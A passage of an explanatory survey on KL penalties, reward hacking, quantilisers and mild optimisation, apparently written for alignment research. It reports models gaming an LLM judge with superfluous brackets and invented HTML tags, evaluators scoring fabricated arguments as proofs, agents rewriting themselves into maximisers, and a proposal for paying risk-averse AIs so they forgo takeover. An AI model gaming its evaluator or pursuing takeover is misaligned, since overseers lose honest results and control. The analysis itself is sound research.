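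If an event has a probability of about 1 in 22,000, always producing it gives a KL divergence of 10 nats. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations would feature a teacher who keeps responding to a student with silence. They infer that the agent was further from human behaviour than from the imitator. They also acknowledge that the experiment doesn't test the theory's claim that reward-maximising behaviour adds little divergence because it is simple to describe. Silence is simple whether or not it earns a high reward.

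Developers often monitor the KL divergence per token, which can be misleading for strategies like this. When Cohen and colleagues lengthened the conversation while keeping the total budget fixed, the divergence per token fell, but the share of empty replies stayed about the same for the 10-nat agent and rose for the 20-nat agent.

A penalty is more effective against a hack that requires the model to keep departing from the reference policy. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) proves that if a model makes its answers agree by abandoning its reasoning, its KL divergence from the reference grows at least in proportion to the length of the reasoning. The proof assumes that the model departs from the reference by at least a fixed amount at a constant fraction of the tokens. As in the silent teacher example, this assumption can fail because the reference model's predictions adapt to what is already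 in the transcript.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator as the reference policy. It gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any sufficiently plausible hypothesis about the people it imitates. These probabilities can sum to less than 1, and the agent asks a person for help with the remaining probability. If the true description of people's behaviour is among the plausible hypotheses, the imitator never gives an action more probability than people do. Any policy within a given KL budget of the imitator is then within the same budget of the people's policy. In the five-action example, one plausible hypothesis that people never take E would rule out E.

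Nobody has a practical way to train such an imitator. Using one would also limit the agent to behaviour that people might produce, and Cohen and colleagues expect this to hold back very capable systems.

A reference policy trained by imitation can also be too certain. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) describes an experiment in which the reference policy's average action was reasonably good, but the researchers made its actions less and less variable. As the variability approached zero, the KL penalty became very large, training became unstable and performance fell. So the penalty can fail because the reference policy gives too much probability to bad actions or too little to good ones.

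### Dropping the penalty for reasoning models

Many recent recipes for training language models to reason have no KL penalty. The reward in such training usually comes from an automatic check, such as whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is correct. *DAPO* (2025), an influential open recipe, omits the KL term from its objective. It limits how much each update gains from changing a token's probability, but only relative to the model that generated the latest batch of responses, so many small updates can add up to a large departure from the original model. *UloRL* (2025) follows DAPO in removing the penalty.

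*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of the open models GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 also dropped the penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards, while the developers of Kimi K2 kept it to stabilise training. The reports on these models date from 2025 and don't show how companies train the most capable closed models in 2026.

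The usual reason for dropping the penalty is that it slows training and may not improve the result. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) cites the opposing argument that staying close to a stable reference reduces overfitting to misleading rewards. Experiments by Ackermann and colleagues suggest that whether the penalty helps depends on how easily the model can exploit the reward. They trained small Qwen 2.5 models on the GSM8K mathematics problems with two kinds of reward. In one, a fixed rule checked the answer and its format. In the other, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that could see the correct answer graded each response from 1 to 5. The table gives accuracy on test problems.

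| Source of reward | Model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| Fixed rule | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| Language model | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| Language model | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |

With the fixed rule, the penalty reduced accuracy or made little difference. When the language model was the judge, training improved the larger model with the penalty and ruined it without one. Models trained without a penalty raised their scores from the judge by adding superfluous brackets and invented HTML tags, while their accuracy collapsed.

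Even a rule-based reward can pull training in an unwanted direction. On MATH, a harder set of problems, an unregularised model kept improving on the easiest questions after the first 250 steps, but its accuracy on the hardest group fell from 15.2% to 14.3%. Ackermann and colleagues count this as a form of reward hacking. Under the definition used here, it counts only if the designers give hard questions more weight than the reward does.

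### Entropy collapse

The theory predicts that training without a penalty will approach a corner, and measurements of entropy suggest that it does. Cui, Zhang and colleagues found in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) that entropy fell sharply early in training whenever developers did nothing to prevent it. According to a 2025 summary of the paper, they tested eleven open models with three training algorithms and no KL penalty. After 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, entropy had fallen by 73% and the models had made 76% of their eventual gain in performance. Entropy then kept falling towards zero.

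Cui and colleagues fit the relation between performance $P$ and entropy $H$ with

$$P = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants for a given model and task. If the fit holds, performance can't exceed $b - a$, the value at zero entropy, so a model that uses up its entropy early stops improving. They trace the fall to a correlation: training usually raises the probability of tokens that were already likely, because those are also the tokens that tend to earn high rewards. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) likewise attributes most of the collapse to tokens from responses that score better than average. It also finds that models with more severe collapse are less well calibrated, so their confidence is a poorer guide to whether they are right.

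Entropy collapse isn't evidence of reward hacking, since a model that always gives the one correct answer also has zero entropy. Reward hacking also doesn't always lower entropy. As $\beta$ falls in the five-action example, entropy at first rises while the policy becomes more harmful, because the action that gains the most probability was initially rare. Entropy drops below the reference policy's 1.29 only as $\beta$ falls further, and it is 1.11 at $\beta = 1$.

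Cui and colleagues propose applying a KL penalty only to the tokens that contribute most to the fall in entropy. *Recipe*, a documentation page for the open-source training library verl, reports that their methods beat a standard algorithm by an average of 2.0% for a model with 7 billion parameters and 6.4% for one with 32 billion. This penalty is meant to keep the model exploring, so these gains don't measure how well it protects against a faulty reward.

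### Loss of variety with the penalty in place

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising expected reward creates the pressure towards a single outcome, and that a KL penalty only opposes that pressure. This agrees with the result that a linear objective has its maximum at a corner. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) goes further and argues that even the optimal policy under the penalised objective often has little variety, however well developers train the model.

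Their argument compares the probabilities of two responses under the optimal policy:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\;e^{(\tilde R(y_1)-\tilde R(y_2))/\beta}$$

The paper's project page (2026) gives 0.001 as an example of a low $\beta$. At that value, if one response scores just 0.01 more than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's becomes about 22,000 times what it was in the reference policy. If the two responses have equal rewards, which is common when the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the ratio does not change. A correct solution that was 100 times less likely than another correct solution therefore remains 100 times less likely at every $\beta$.

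GX-Chen and colleagues therefore raise the reward of rare responses that score well. To make the rarer solution equally likely at $\beta = 0.001$, they would add $0.001 \times \log 100 \approx 0.0046$ to its reward. They report that the method improved quality and variety in language models and in models that design molecules.

However, the property they remove is a safeguard when the proxy is unreliable. If designers cap the proxy at 4 in the five-action example, D and E tie, but a weak KL penalty still keeps the probability of E at about 1%. Making D and E equally likely would reduce the true return from 2.96 to −48. When a rare response exploits the check on correctness, the reference policy's preference for common responses may be the only protection, although that preference is a nuisance when the check is sound.

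Changing the type of penalty may not restore variety. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) notes that training on checkable answers often raises accuracy on a single attempt but lowers the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds. It attributes this partly to the standard form of KL divergence and recommends considering alternatives. GX-Chen and colleagues find that reversing the direction of the divergence doesn't solve the problem, because both directions tend to favour a narrow set of responses when the penalty is weak.

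### Resetting the reference policy

Some developers keep the penalty but periodically replace the reference policy with the current model. If training reaches the optimum each time, this is the same as weakening the penalty. The first stage gives a policy proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{\tilde R/\beta}$. The second stage uses that policy as its reference and multiplies by $e^{\tilde R/\beta}$ again, so after $k$ stages the policy is proportional to

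$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{k\tilde R(a)/\beta}$$

This policy is optimal under a penalty of strength $\beta/k$ for leaving the original model. In the five-action example, eight stages at $\beta = 8$, which looks cautious, produce the same policy as one stage at $\beta = 1$, and it takes E 63% of the time. After sixteen stages, the policy takes E 99.9% of the time. With enough stages, it concentrates on the actions with the highest proxy reward.

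Ackermann and colleagues derived the same equivalence but found that resets often worked better than a fixed reference. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts using a learned proxy, and treated a larger reward model as the true reward. The table shows how often the trained model's summary scored higher than a reference summary on the true reward.

| Model | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
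|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 82.5% | 82.0% |

On the smaller Pythia model, none of the weaker penalties tried with a fixed reference matched the resets. The equivalence holds only for exact optima, so the difference must come from how training proceeds.

Ackermann and colleagues base their explanation on the shape of the proxy reward around the trained model. At a sharp maximum, a small change in the model's parameters greatly reduces the proxy reward. If the true reward changes only gradually between similar responses, a sharp peak in the proxy must be at least partly an error. In each stage, they kept training long after the reward had levelled off. During that time the gradient shrank, the maximum flattened and the proxy became more accurate on the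 model's own responses. The next stage then started from a region where the proxy was more reliable.

To use this effect directly, they dropped the KL penalty and penalised the squared length of the gradient instead. The next table shows each method's win rate against reference responses, after tuning, on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, with GPT-4.1 Nano as the judge.

| Method | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
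|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient penalty | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Resets had no consistent advantage on this task, and the gradient penalty did best at every size. On GSM8K with the language model as judge, the gradient penalty reached 41.0% accuracy for the smaller model and 67.8% for the larger one, compared with 24.2% and 55.5% for the KL penalty.

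These are the strongest results here for replacing the KL penalty, but the models were small and the theory makes strong assumptions. The proof treats responses as points in a continuous space, where the true reward can't change abruptly. But in mathematics, changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that the gradient penalty could favour a maximum that is flat but wrong. E would be such a maximum if the proxy gave a high reward to every response resembling it.

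Work on image generators suggests keeping some penalty for leaving the original model. In *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn that a reference which follows the current model too closely lets the model drift and can amplify reward hacking. They use a moving reference but add a KL penalty for moving away from the fixed original model.

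### Penalising only doubtful responses

The KL penalty discourages all departures from the reference policy, including those designers want. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, argue that only responses with misleading proxy rewards need it. Their method for image generators compares each image's ranking under the proxy with its average ranking under two other reward models, and applies the penalty only to images that the proxy ranks unusually highly by comparison. They report that penalising about 10% of images was enough to prevent reward hacking. The method depends on the reward models making different mistakes, since an image that all three overrated would escape the penalty.

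Wang and colleagues instead adjust the reference policy's influence by raising its probabilities to a power before applying the exponential. This adds a fixed penalty for rarity to the KL penalty. In the five-action example, squaring the reference probabilities at $\beta = 2$ reduces the probability of E from 4.6% to 0.02% and raises the true return from −2.1 to 2.06. The same change would suppress a rare but excellent response just as strongly. They therefore choose the power and the weight on the proxy using a small set of prompts for which they know the true reward. In their experiments on visual questions and mathematics, this made the models more robust to reward hacking. Developers need some measurements of true reward for this calibration, which can detect a rare exploit only if one appears among the sampled responses.

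## What does mild optimisation give up, and would capable systems stay mild?

Mild optimisation gives up whatever the reference policy almost never does, including things the designers want. A quantiliser with $q = 0.1$ makes no outcome more than 10 times as likely as it is under the reference policy. If the reference policy succeeds at a task once in a thousand attempts, the quantiliser succeeds at most once in a hundred. The same cap limits how often the quantiliser builds a maximiser to do the work for it, but this helps only if the reference policy rarely builds one.

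### The limit set by a weak reference policy

The same limit that applies to a quantiliser's hidden harm also applies to its benefits. If true rewards are never negative, the quantiliser's true return is at most $1/q$ times that of the reference policy.

A KL penalty sets a softer limit. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns 0 and the reference policy succeeds with probability $p$. The optimal policy then succeeds half the time when

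$$\beta = \frac{1}{\log\left((1-p)/p\right)}$$

This value of $\beta$ is 0.145 if the reference policy succeeds once in a thousand attempts and 0.072 if it succeeds once in a million. Developers can therefore make rare successes more likely by weakening the penalty. But at $\beta = 0.145$, overrating an action by 1 also multiplies its odds by about 1,000.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* tested penalties with weak reference policies in four simulated tasks:

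| Task | Reference policy | What the proxy maximiser does |
|---|---|---|
| Setting pandemic restrictions | Imitates real policies | Keeps strict lockdowns when infections are low, because the proxy omits their political cost |
| Giving insulin to a diabetic patient | Imitates a few expert demonstrations | Sacrifices the patient's health to save money |
| Controlling autonomous cars | Imitates a few human drivers | Blocks the on-ramp to raise average speed |
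| Watering tomatoes in a gridworld | Waters only some of them | Goes to a sprinkler that makes dry tomatoes look watered |

For each task, the experimenters trained a policy on the proxy with a penalty for departing from the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues had proposed several such penalties, and the experimenters used the one that performed best. That policy earned less true reward than one trained on a corrected proxy. According to the paper, this was because the reference policies weren't good enough for any of the penalties to work well.

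This result comes from four tasks, and the paper doesn't prove a general limit. Correction also has an advantage in the comparison because it uses extra feedback that the penalised policy never receives. However, methods that combined a penalty with such feedback did no better than correction either.

### Correcting the reward

The paper's alternative starts with the designers' proxy and repeats three steps:

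1. Train a policy to maximise the current reward.
2. Show a person pairs of runs, one from this policy and one from the reference policy, and ask which is better.
3. Fit a correction to the original proxy so that the corrected reward agrees with the person's answers.

Many corrections would fit the same answers, so the method penalises changes to the reward of runs that the original proxy ranked correctly. Where the proxy ranked a pair wrongly, the method is biased towards lowering the reward of the worse run rather than raising that of the better one, which suits proxies that overrate bad behaviour. Both biases weaken over time, so the method can still learn other kinds of correction. Without them, the corrected reward wrongly favoured some of the reference policy's poor actions.

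In the five-action example, the first round of training would produce a policy that always takes E. A person would prefer D, so the correction would lower E's reward. Maximisation helps here because it finds the action that the proxy overrates, which an engineer sampling from the reference policy would probably miss. But someone has to observe the bad policy to correct the reward, which is harmless in a simulator but may not be elsewhere.

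The corrected rewards produced policies that beat the reference policy in all four tasks. After two corrections, the method beat every alternative except in the traffic task, where it tied with learning a reward from scratch. By the end, it matched or beat all of them in every task. It did so even with a randomly initialised reference policy, which only has to provide a useful contrast. A method that compared only runs from the proxy-trained policy learned much less, even with many more comparisons.

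These results are averages over three training runs, and a simulated judge with access to the true reward gave the answers. In the insulin task, training for longer on the corrected reward eventually made performance worse. The final policy still maximises a linear objective, so it tends towards an extreme, and the remaining errors in the reward matter.

Optimising less doesn't correct a bad reward, either. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) attributes reward hacking to two separate causes with separate remedies. The first is that a simple score can't represent everything people want, and the second is the optimisation pressure that pushes a policy towards the score's blind spots. The paper adds a third cause, which is that the policy and the system that evaluates it adapt to each other and preserve the blind spots.

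One of their examples is an evaluator that gives a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score. Suppose the reference model writes three fabricated arguments for every valid proof, and both kinds get the top score. A quantiliser keeps that ratio for every $q$, and so does a KL penalty for every $\beta$. Only a better evaluator or a better reference model can improve the ratio.

### Tasks that the reference policy never accomplishes

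Changing the probabilities of existing behaviour can't produce behaviour whose probability is zero, and a similar problem arises in practice when success is very rare. Arbital suggests that a quantiliser would probably fall short of good long-run outcomes if they are very improbable under the status quo.

A quantiliser can still achieve rare successes if serious harm is much rarer. Suppose the top-scoring 0.01% of the reference policy's plans all succeed, and one plan in a billion causes a catastrophe. With $q = 0.0001$, the quantiliser always succeeds and causes a catastrophe with probability at most 1 in 100,000. If catastrophes were as common as successes, the same $q$ would give no useful bound on their probability.

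A quantiliser can also combine familiar steps into a new achievement. Suppose a project needs 20 correct steps, and the reference policy takes each one with probability 0.1, so it completes the project once in $10^{20}$ attempts. Quantilising whole plans with $q = 0.1$ raises this only to once in $10^{19}$. Quantilising each step separately with the same $q$ completes the project every time, provided the proxy ranks the correct step highest. But the share-selling agent crashed the market through the same multiplication across steps. A cap loose enough to allow new beneficial combinations also allows harmful ones, unless the designers can tell them apart.

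Neither answer helps if the task requires a step the reference policy would never take. Designers would then need a different reference policy and would have to show that its hidden harm is low.

### Is a quantiliser just a maximiser with few bits?

Another objection is that quantilising isn't safe because a $q$-quantiliser is equivalent to a maximiser that can output only about $\log_2(1/q)$ bits. With $q = 1/1{,}000$, that is about 10 bits. Limiting a maximiser's output this way isn't obviously safe, since a short instruction might be enough to start a dangerous program.

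The argument compares performance in both directions:

- **The quantiliser does at least as well as the maximiser.** There are fewer than $2^{n+1}$ strategies of at most $n$ bits. If the reference policy chooses among them uniformly, the best one has a probability above $2^{-(n+1)}$. A quantiliser with $q = 2^{-(n+1)}$ therefore picks it, or one that scores equally well.
- **The maximiser does at least as well as the quantiliser.** A pseudo-random generator can produce a list of strategies sampled from the reference policy. The first $10/q$ strategies include one from the top-scoring fraction $q$ with a probability of more than 99.99%. Giving its position on the list takes about $\log_2(1/q)$ bits plus a few more. A maximiser can output that position, or anything else of the same length that scores higher.

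The first part depends on the reference policy favouring strategies with short descriptions. A policy that imitates people may almost never follow a strategy that takes only ten bits to describe. The second part shows only that the maximiser's proxy reward is at least as high. It doesn't limit how much more likely the maximiser makes any particular strategy, and the quantiliser's guarantee depends on such a limit.

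In the five-action example, three bits are enough to specify any action, or one of eight random draws from the reference policy. Three bits also correspond to $q = 1/8$.

| Method | Probability of E | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser that can name any action | 100% | 10 | −100 |
| Maximiser that chooses among eight draws from the reference policy | 0.8% | 3.56 | 2.68 |
| Quantiliser with $q = 1/8$ | 0.8% | 3.85 | 2.97 |

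The second method, best-of-8, maximises and applies three bits of selection, but it has the same cap on density ratios as the quantiliser because its options come from the reference policy. The number of bits measures how strongly a method selects, while its safety depends on the distribution it selects from. The objection is correct that a value of $q$ means little without a suitable reference policy.

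### Would a mild agent build a maximiser?

A mild agent could stop being mild by rewriting itself as a maximiser or by building one. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, makes this argument about satisficers, which accept any plan whose expected utility reaches a threshold. If $U$ is the agent's utility, then

$$\mathbb E[U \mid \text{a maximiser of } U \text{ exists}] \ \ge\ \mathbb E[U \mid \text{a satisficer of } U \text{ exists}]$$

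The inequality holds if the two agents have the same knowledge and abilities and others treat them alike, since the maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected utility. So whenever remaining a satisficer would reach the threshold, becoming a maximiser would reach it too. Armstrong adds that a self-improving agent may find it simpler to rewrite itself than to work out a complicated plan.

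The inequality shows only that a satisficer may become a maximiser. A commenter gave an example in which it must. The agent wants an expected total of at least 9 paperclips and enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If it loses the toss, it gets 8 paperclips. If it wins, it can take 9 or refuse them and get 10. A satisficer would take the 9, so its expected total before the toss is 8.5. A maximiser would hold out for the 10, so its expected total is 9. The satisficer can therefore meet its threshold only by becoming a maximiser before the toss.

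This case depends on the satisficer judging each move separately. If it chose a complete strategy in advance, it could commit to refusing the 9 and would have no reason to rewrite itself. It would act like a maximiser in the game show, but where several strategies met the threshold, it could still choose one that was not the best. It is unclear how often real systems would face situations like the game show.

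Arbital describes satisficing as reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable, because a satisficer approves of its own way of choosing but also approves of others. The entry argues informally that a quantiliser is more stable because it is less willing to replace itself with a maximiser.

For a single decision, the cap on density ratios means that if the reference policy builds a maximiser with probability $b$, the quantiliser does so with probability at most $b/q$. When $b$ is one in a billion and $q = 0.01$, the limit is one in ten million.

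This protection can be much weaker over several decisions. Suppose building a maximiser takes three steps, each of which the reference policy takes once in a thousand opportunities. An agent that quantilises each step with $q = 0.01$ can take each one 10% of the time, so it can finish the maximiser once in a thousand attempts. The reference policy might also build maximisers routinely. For example, a policy that imitates machine-learning engineers would often train systems to maximise a reward, and a quantiliser based on it could then do so every time.

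Designers could try to forbid a system from building maximisers, but they would have to define what counts as one. According to Arbital, even a thermostat forces part of the world towards a particular state, and at many steps in its reasoning an agent could as easily take the best option as a random good one. The entry predicts that self-replacement will be hard to reproduce in the machine-learning systems of its time or in a toy problem, and that progress will come mainly from theory. The single-decision limit has therefore been proved only for an idealised quantiliser, and it is a conjecture that a capable trained system would remain mild.

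### Pressure from competition

Competition could push developers to optimise harder even if their systems would stay mild, though the evidence for this is indirect. The developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 dropped the KL penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards, where experiments suggest it adds little or reduces accuracy. This shows that some developers drop a restraint when it seems to reduce performance, but not that competition was the reason.

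Competition can also favour restraint when reward hacking makes the product visibly worse. When Ackermann and colleagues used a language model as judge, training without a penalty ruined the larger model's accuracy, and no developer would want to sell the result. This incentive for restraint is weaker when the harm is rare, delayed or falls on someone else, because the developer may see only the gain in proxy reward.

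### Soft optimisation

Designers could let how mildly a system optimises depend on how accurate its proxy is, instead of fixing it at one level. Jeremy Gillen (2023) takes this approach in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, where a more accurate proxy permits harder optimisation.

The earlier guarantee on win rates illustrates the idea. If the proxy and the true reward disagree on a fraction $\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$ of pairs, the cap on density ratios with the best guarantee is

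$$M = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}}}$$

If disagreement falls from 1% of pairs to 0.01%, $M$ rises from about 7 to about 71 and the guaranteed win rate rises from 86% to 98.6%. So a proxy with a hundredth of the error allows selection ten times as strong, and mild optimisation gives up less as proxies improve.

This makes the choice of $q$ less arbitrary, but designers must still measure the proxy's error, including its error on rare actions. Selection still favours overrated options to some extent. A quantiliser that implements the idea maximises a linear objective under a cap and chooses a corner of the smaller polytope.

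### Agents that aim for a target

An agent can also aim for a particular expected result instead of the highest one. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) give the agent several quantities to track and a convex set of acceptable expected totals. In one of their examples, the agent has to buy ten oranges or apples in any combination, for at most €1 each, and gets no credit for buying an eleventh.

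For a single quantity, their method works as follows:

1. Working backwards from the end of the task, compute the lowest and highest expected totals achievable from each state and after each action.
2. In the current state, choose a candidate action by any rule, such as one that favours safe actions.
3. If the candidate can't meet the target by itself, mix it with another action that errs in the opposite direction, so that the average is right.
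4. Take an action from the mixture, see which state results and set a new target for it. The new targets for the possible next states average out to the old one.

For any achievable target, the method finds a policy that meets it. It assumes that the agent knows the transition probabilities, that the environment is finite and that the agent can never return to a state it has left. When the target involves several quantities, the agent describes what is achievable by mixing a few deterministic policies. This works because every achievable set of expected totals is a mixture of those that deterministic policies produce, as we saw with the policy polytope.

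A policy can meet a target in expectation and still be unsafe. In the five-action example, suppose the target is a proxy return of 4. Always taking D meets it and earns a true return of 4. Choosing uniformly at random also meets it, but earns a true return of −18. Taking E a third of the time and A otherwise meets it too, but earns −32.7.

These policies differ in the rule they use in step 2. Dima and colleagues suggest favouring actions that keep the total predictable, resemble a default policy or avoid states from which the agent could cause great disorder. They advise against maximising any of these safety measures and propose choosing actions at random, giving higher probability to those that do well on them. Their numerical experiments measure how long the method takes to find suitable deterministic policies and don't test its safety.

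Of the approaches compared here, this is the only one whose objective doesn't favour a corner. The agent may still end up at one, as it does when it always takes D, and it must if the target is the highest achievable total. An agent that accepts anything above a minimum starts as a satisficer, but the method usually narrows the agent's target as the task proceeds, so the agent avoids maximising in more situations than an ordinary satisficer.

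A target with an upper limit may also give the agent a reason not to become a maximiser. One commenter on Armstrong's post imagined an agent that aims for an expected number of paperclips between 8 and 11. A paperclip maximiser would overshoot that range, so the agent would prefer to stay as it is. Armstrong replied that such an agent is already a maximiser, with a bounded utility function. It might also build a powerful system that reliably makes exactly ten paperclips, whatever the side effects.

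### Risk-averse AIs

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, keeps maximisation and changes what the system maximises. The proposal concerns AIs that turn out to have goals their developers didn't intend. It recommends training them so that each additional unit of resources is worth less to them than the one before, using the utility function

$$u(w) = 1 - e^{-\alpha w}$$

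where $w$ is the AI's wealth in dollars and $\alpha$ sets its aversion to risk. Such an AI would prefer a likely small payment to a less likely takeover.

Suppose an attempted takeover succeeds with probability $s$ and otherwise leaves the AI with nothing. If the AI cooperates, it expects to receive a payment $x$ with probability $p$. The utility of a successful takeover is at most 1, so the AI cooperates if $p(1-e^{-\alpha x}) > s$, or

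$$x > \frac{1}{\alpha}\log\frac{p}{p-s}$$

With $\alpha = 0.01$, $s = 0.50$ and $p = 0.51$, a payment of $394 is enough, whereas an AI that valued resources linearly would require more than 98% of everything it could gain by taking over. Even with $\alpha = 0.000001$, the payment would be only about $3.9 million. But if the AI thinks takeover is at least as likely as payment, no offer is large enough. Forethought therefore expects the method to work for moderately powerful AIs and to fail for those that are nearly certain that a takeover would succeed.

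Risk-averse AIs still choose a corner because, although their utility curves with wealth, their expected utility is linear in the probabilities of outcomes. If we include wealth in the state and make the reward the utility of final wealth, the theorem about deterministic policies applies unchanged. Risk aversion also doesn't correct a proxy that overrates an outcome that is certain. In the five-action example, applying $u$ to the proxy rewards doesn't change their order, so the AI still takes E every time.

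Keeping expected-utility maximisation has an advantage for stability. Forethought points out that these preferences satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, so the usual arguments that an agent could be tricked into certain losses don't apply. A common reason for abandoning risk aversion is that many gambles together can be attractive even when each one isn't. With this utility function, that can't happen for independent gambles with outcomes $x_1$ and $x_2$, because

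$$\mathbb E\left[e^{-\alpha(x_1+x_2)}\right] = \mathbb E\left[e^{-\alpha x_1}\right]\,\mathbb E\left[e^{-\alpha x_2}\right]$$

The AI rejects a gamble when its factor is above 1. If two gambles both have factors above 1, the product of those factors is also above 1, so the AI also rejects the pair. These results remove some reasons for a system to change its preferences, but they don't prove that a trained system would keep those preferences.

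Risk aversion can also be dangerous if the AI cares directly about the wrong thing. Forethought gives the example of an AI that cares only about human welfare and tries to drive humanity extinct to avoid a tiny chance of an even worse future. The proposal therefore recommends combining risk aversion with respect for instructions and rules.

Forethought told a reader who had raised quantilisers that how to train one is an open problem. Developers can already approximate a quantiliser for single responses by sampling many and picking at random among the best, but nobody has a comparable method for a system that plans its own long projects.

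Training for risk aversion is easier to check, because developers can offer an AI gambles and calculate which choice the utility function recommends. They could train it on prizes below $1,000 and test it on prizes up to $100,000. In initial experiments that Forethought cites, language models trained on low stakes remained substantially but imperfectly risk-averse at astronomically high stakes. Developers can't safely offer an AI a real opportunity to take over, so they would have to rely on its choices in such tests.
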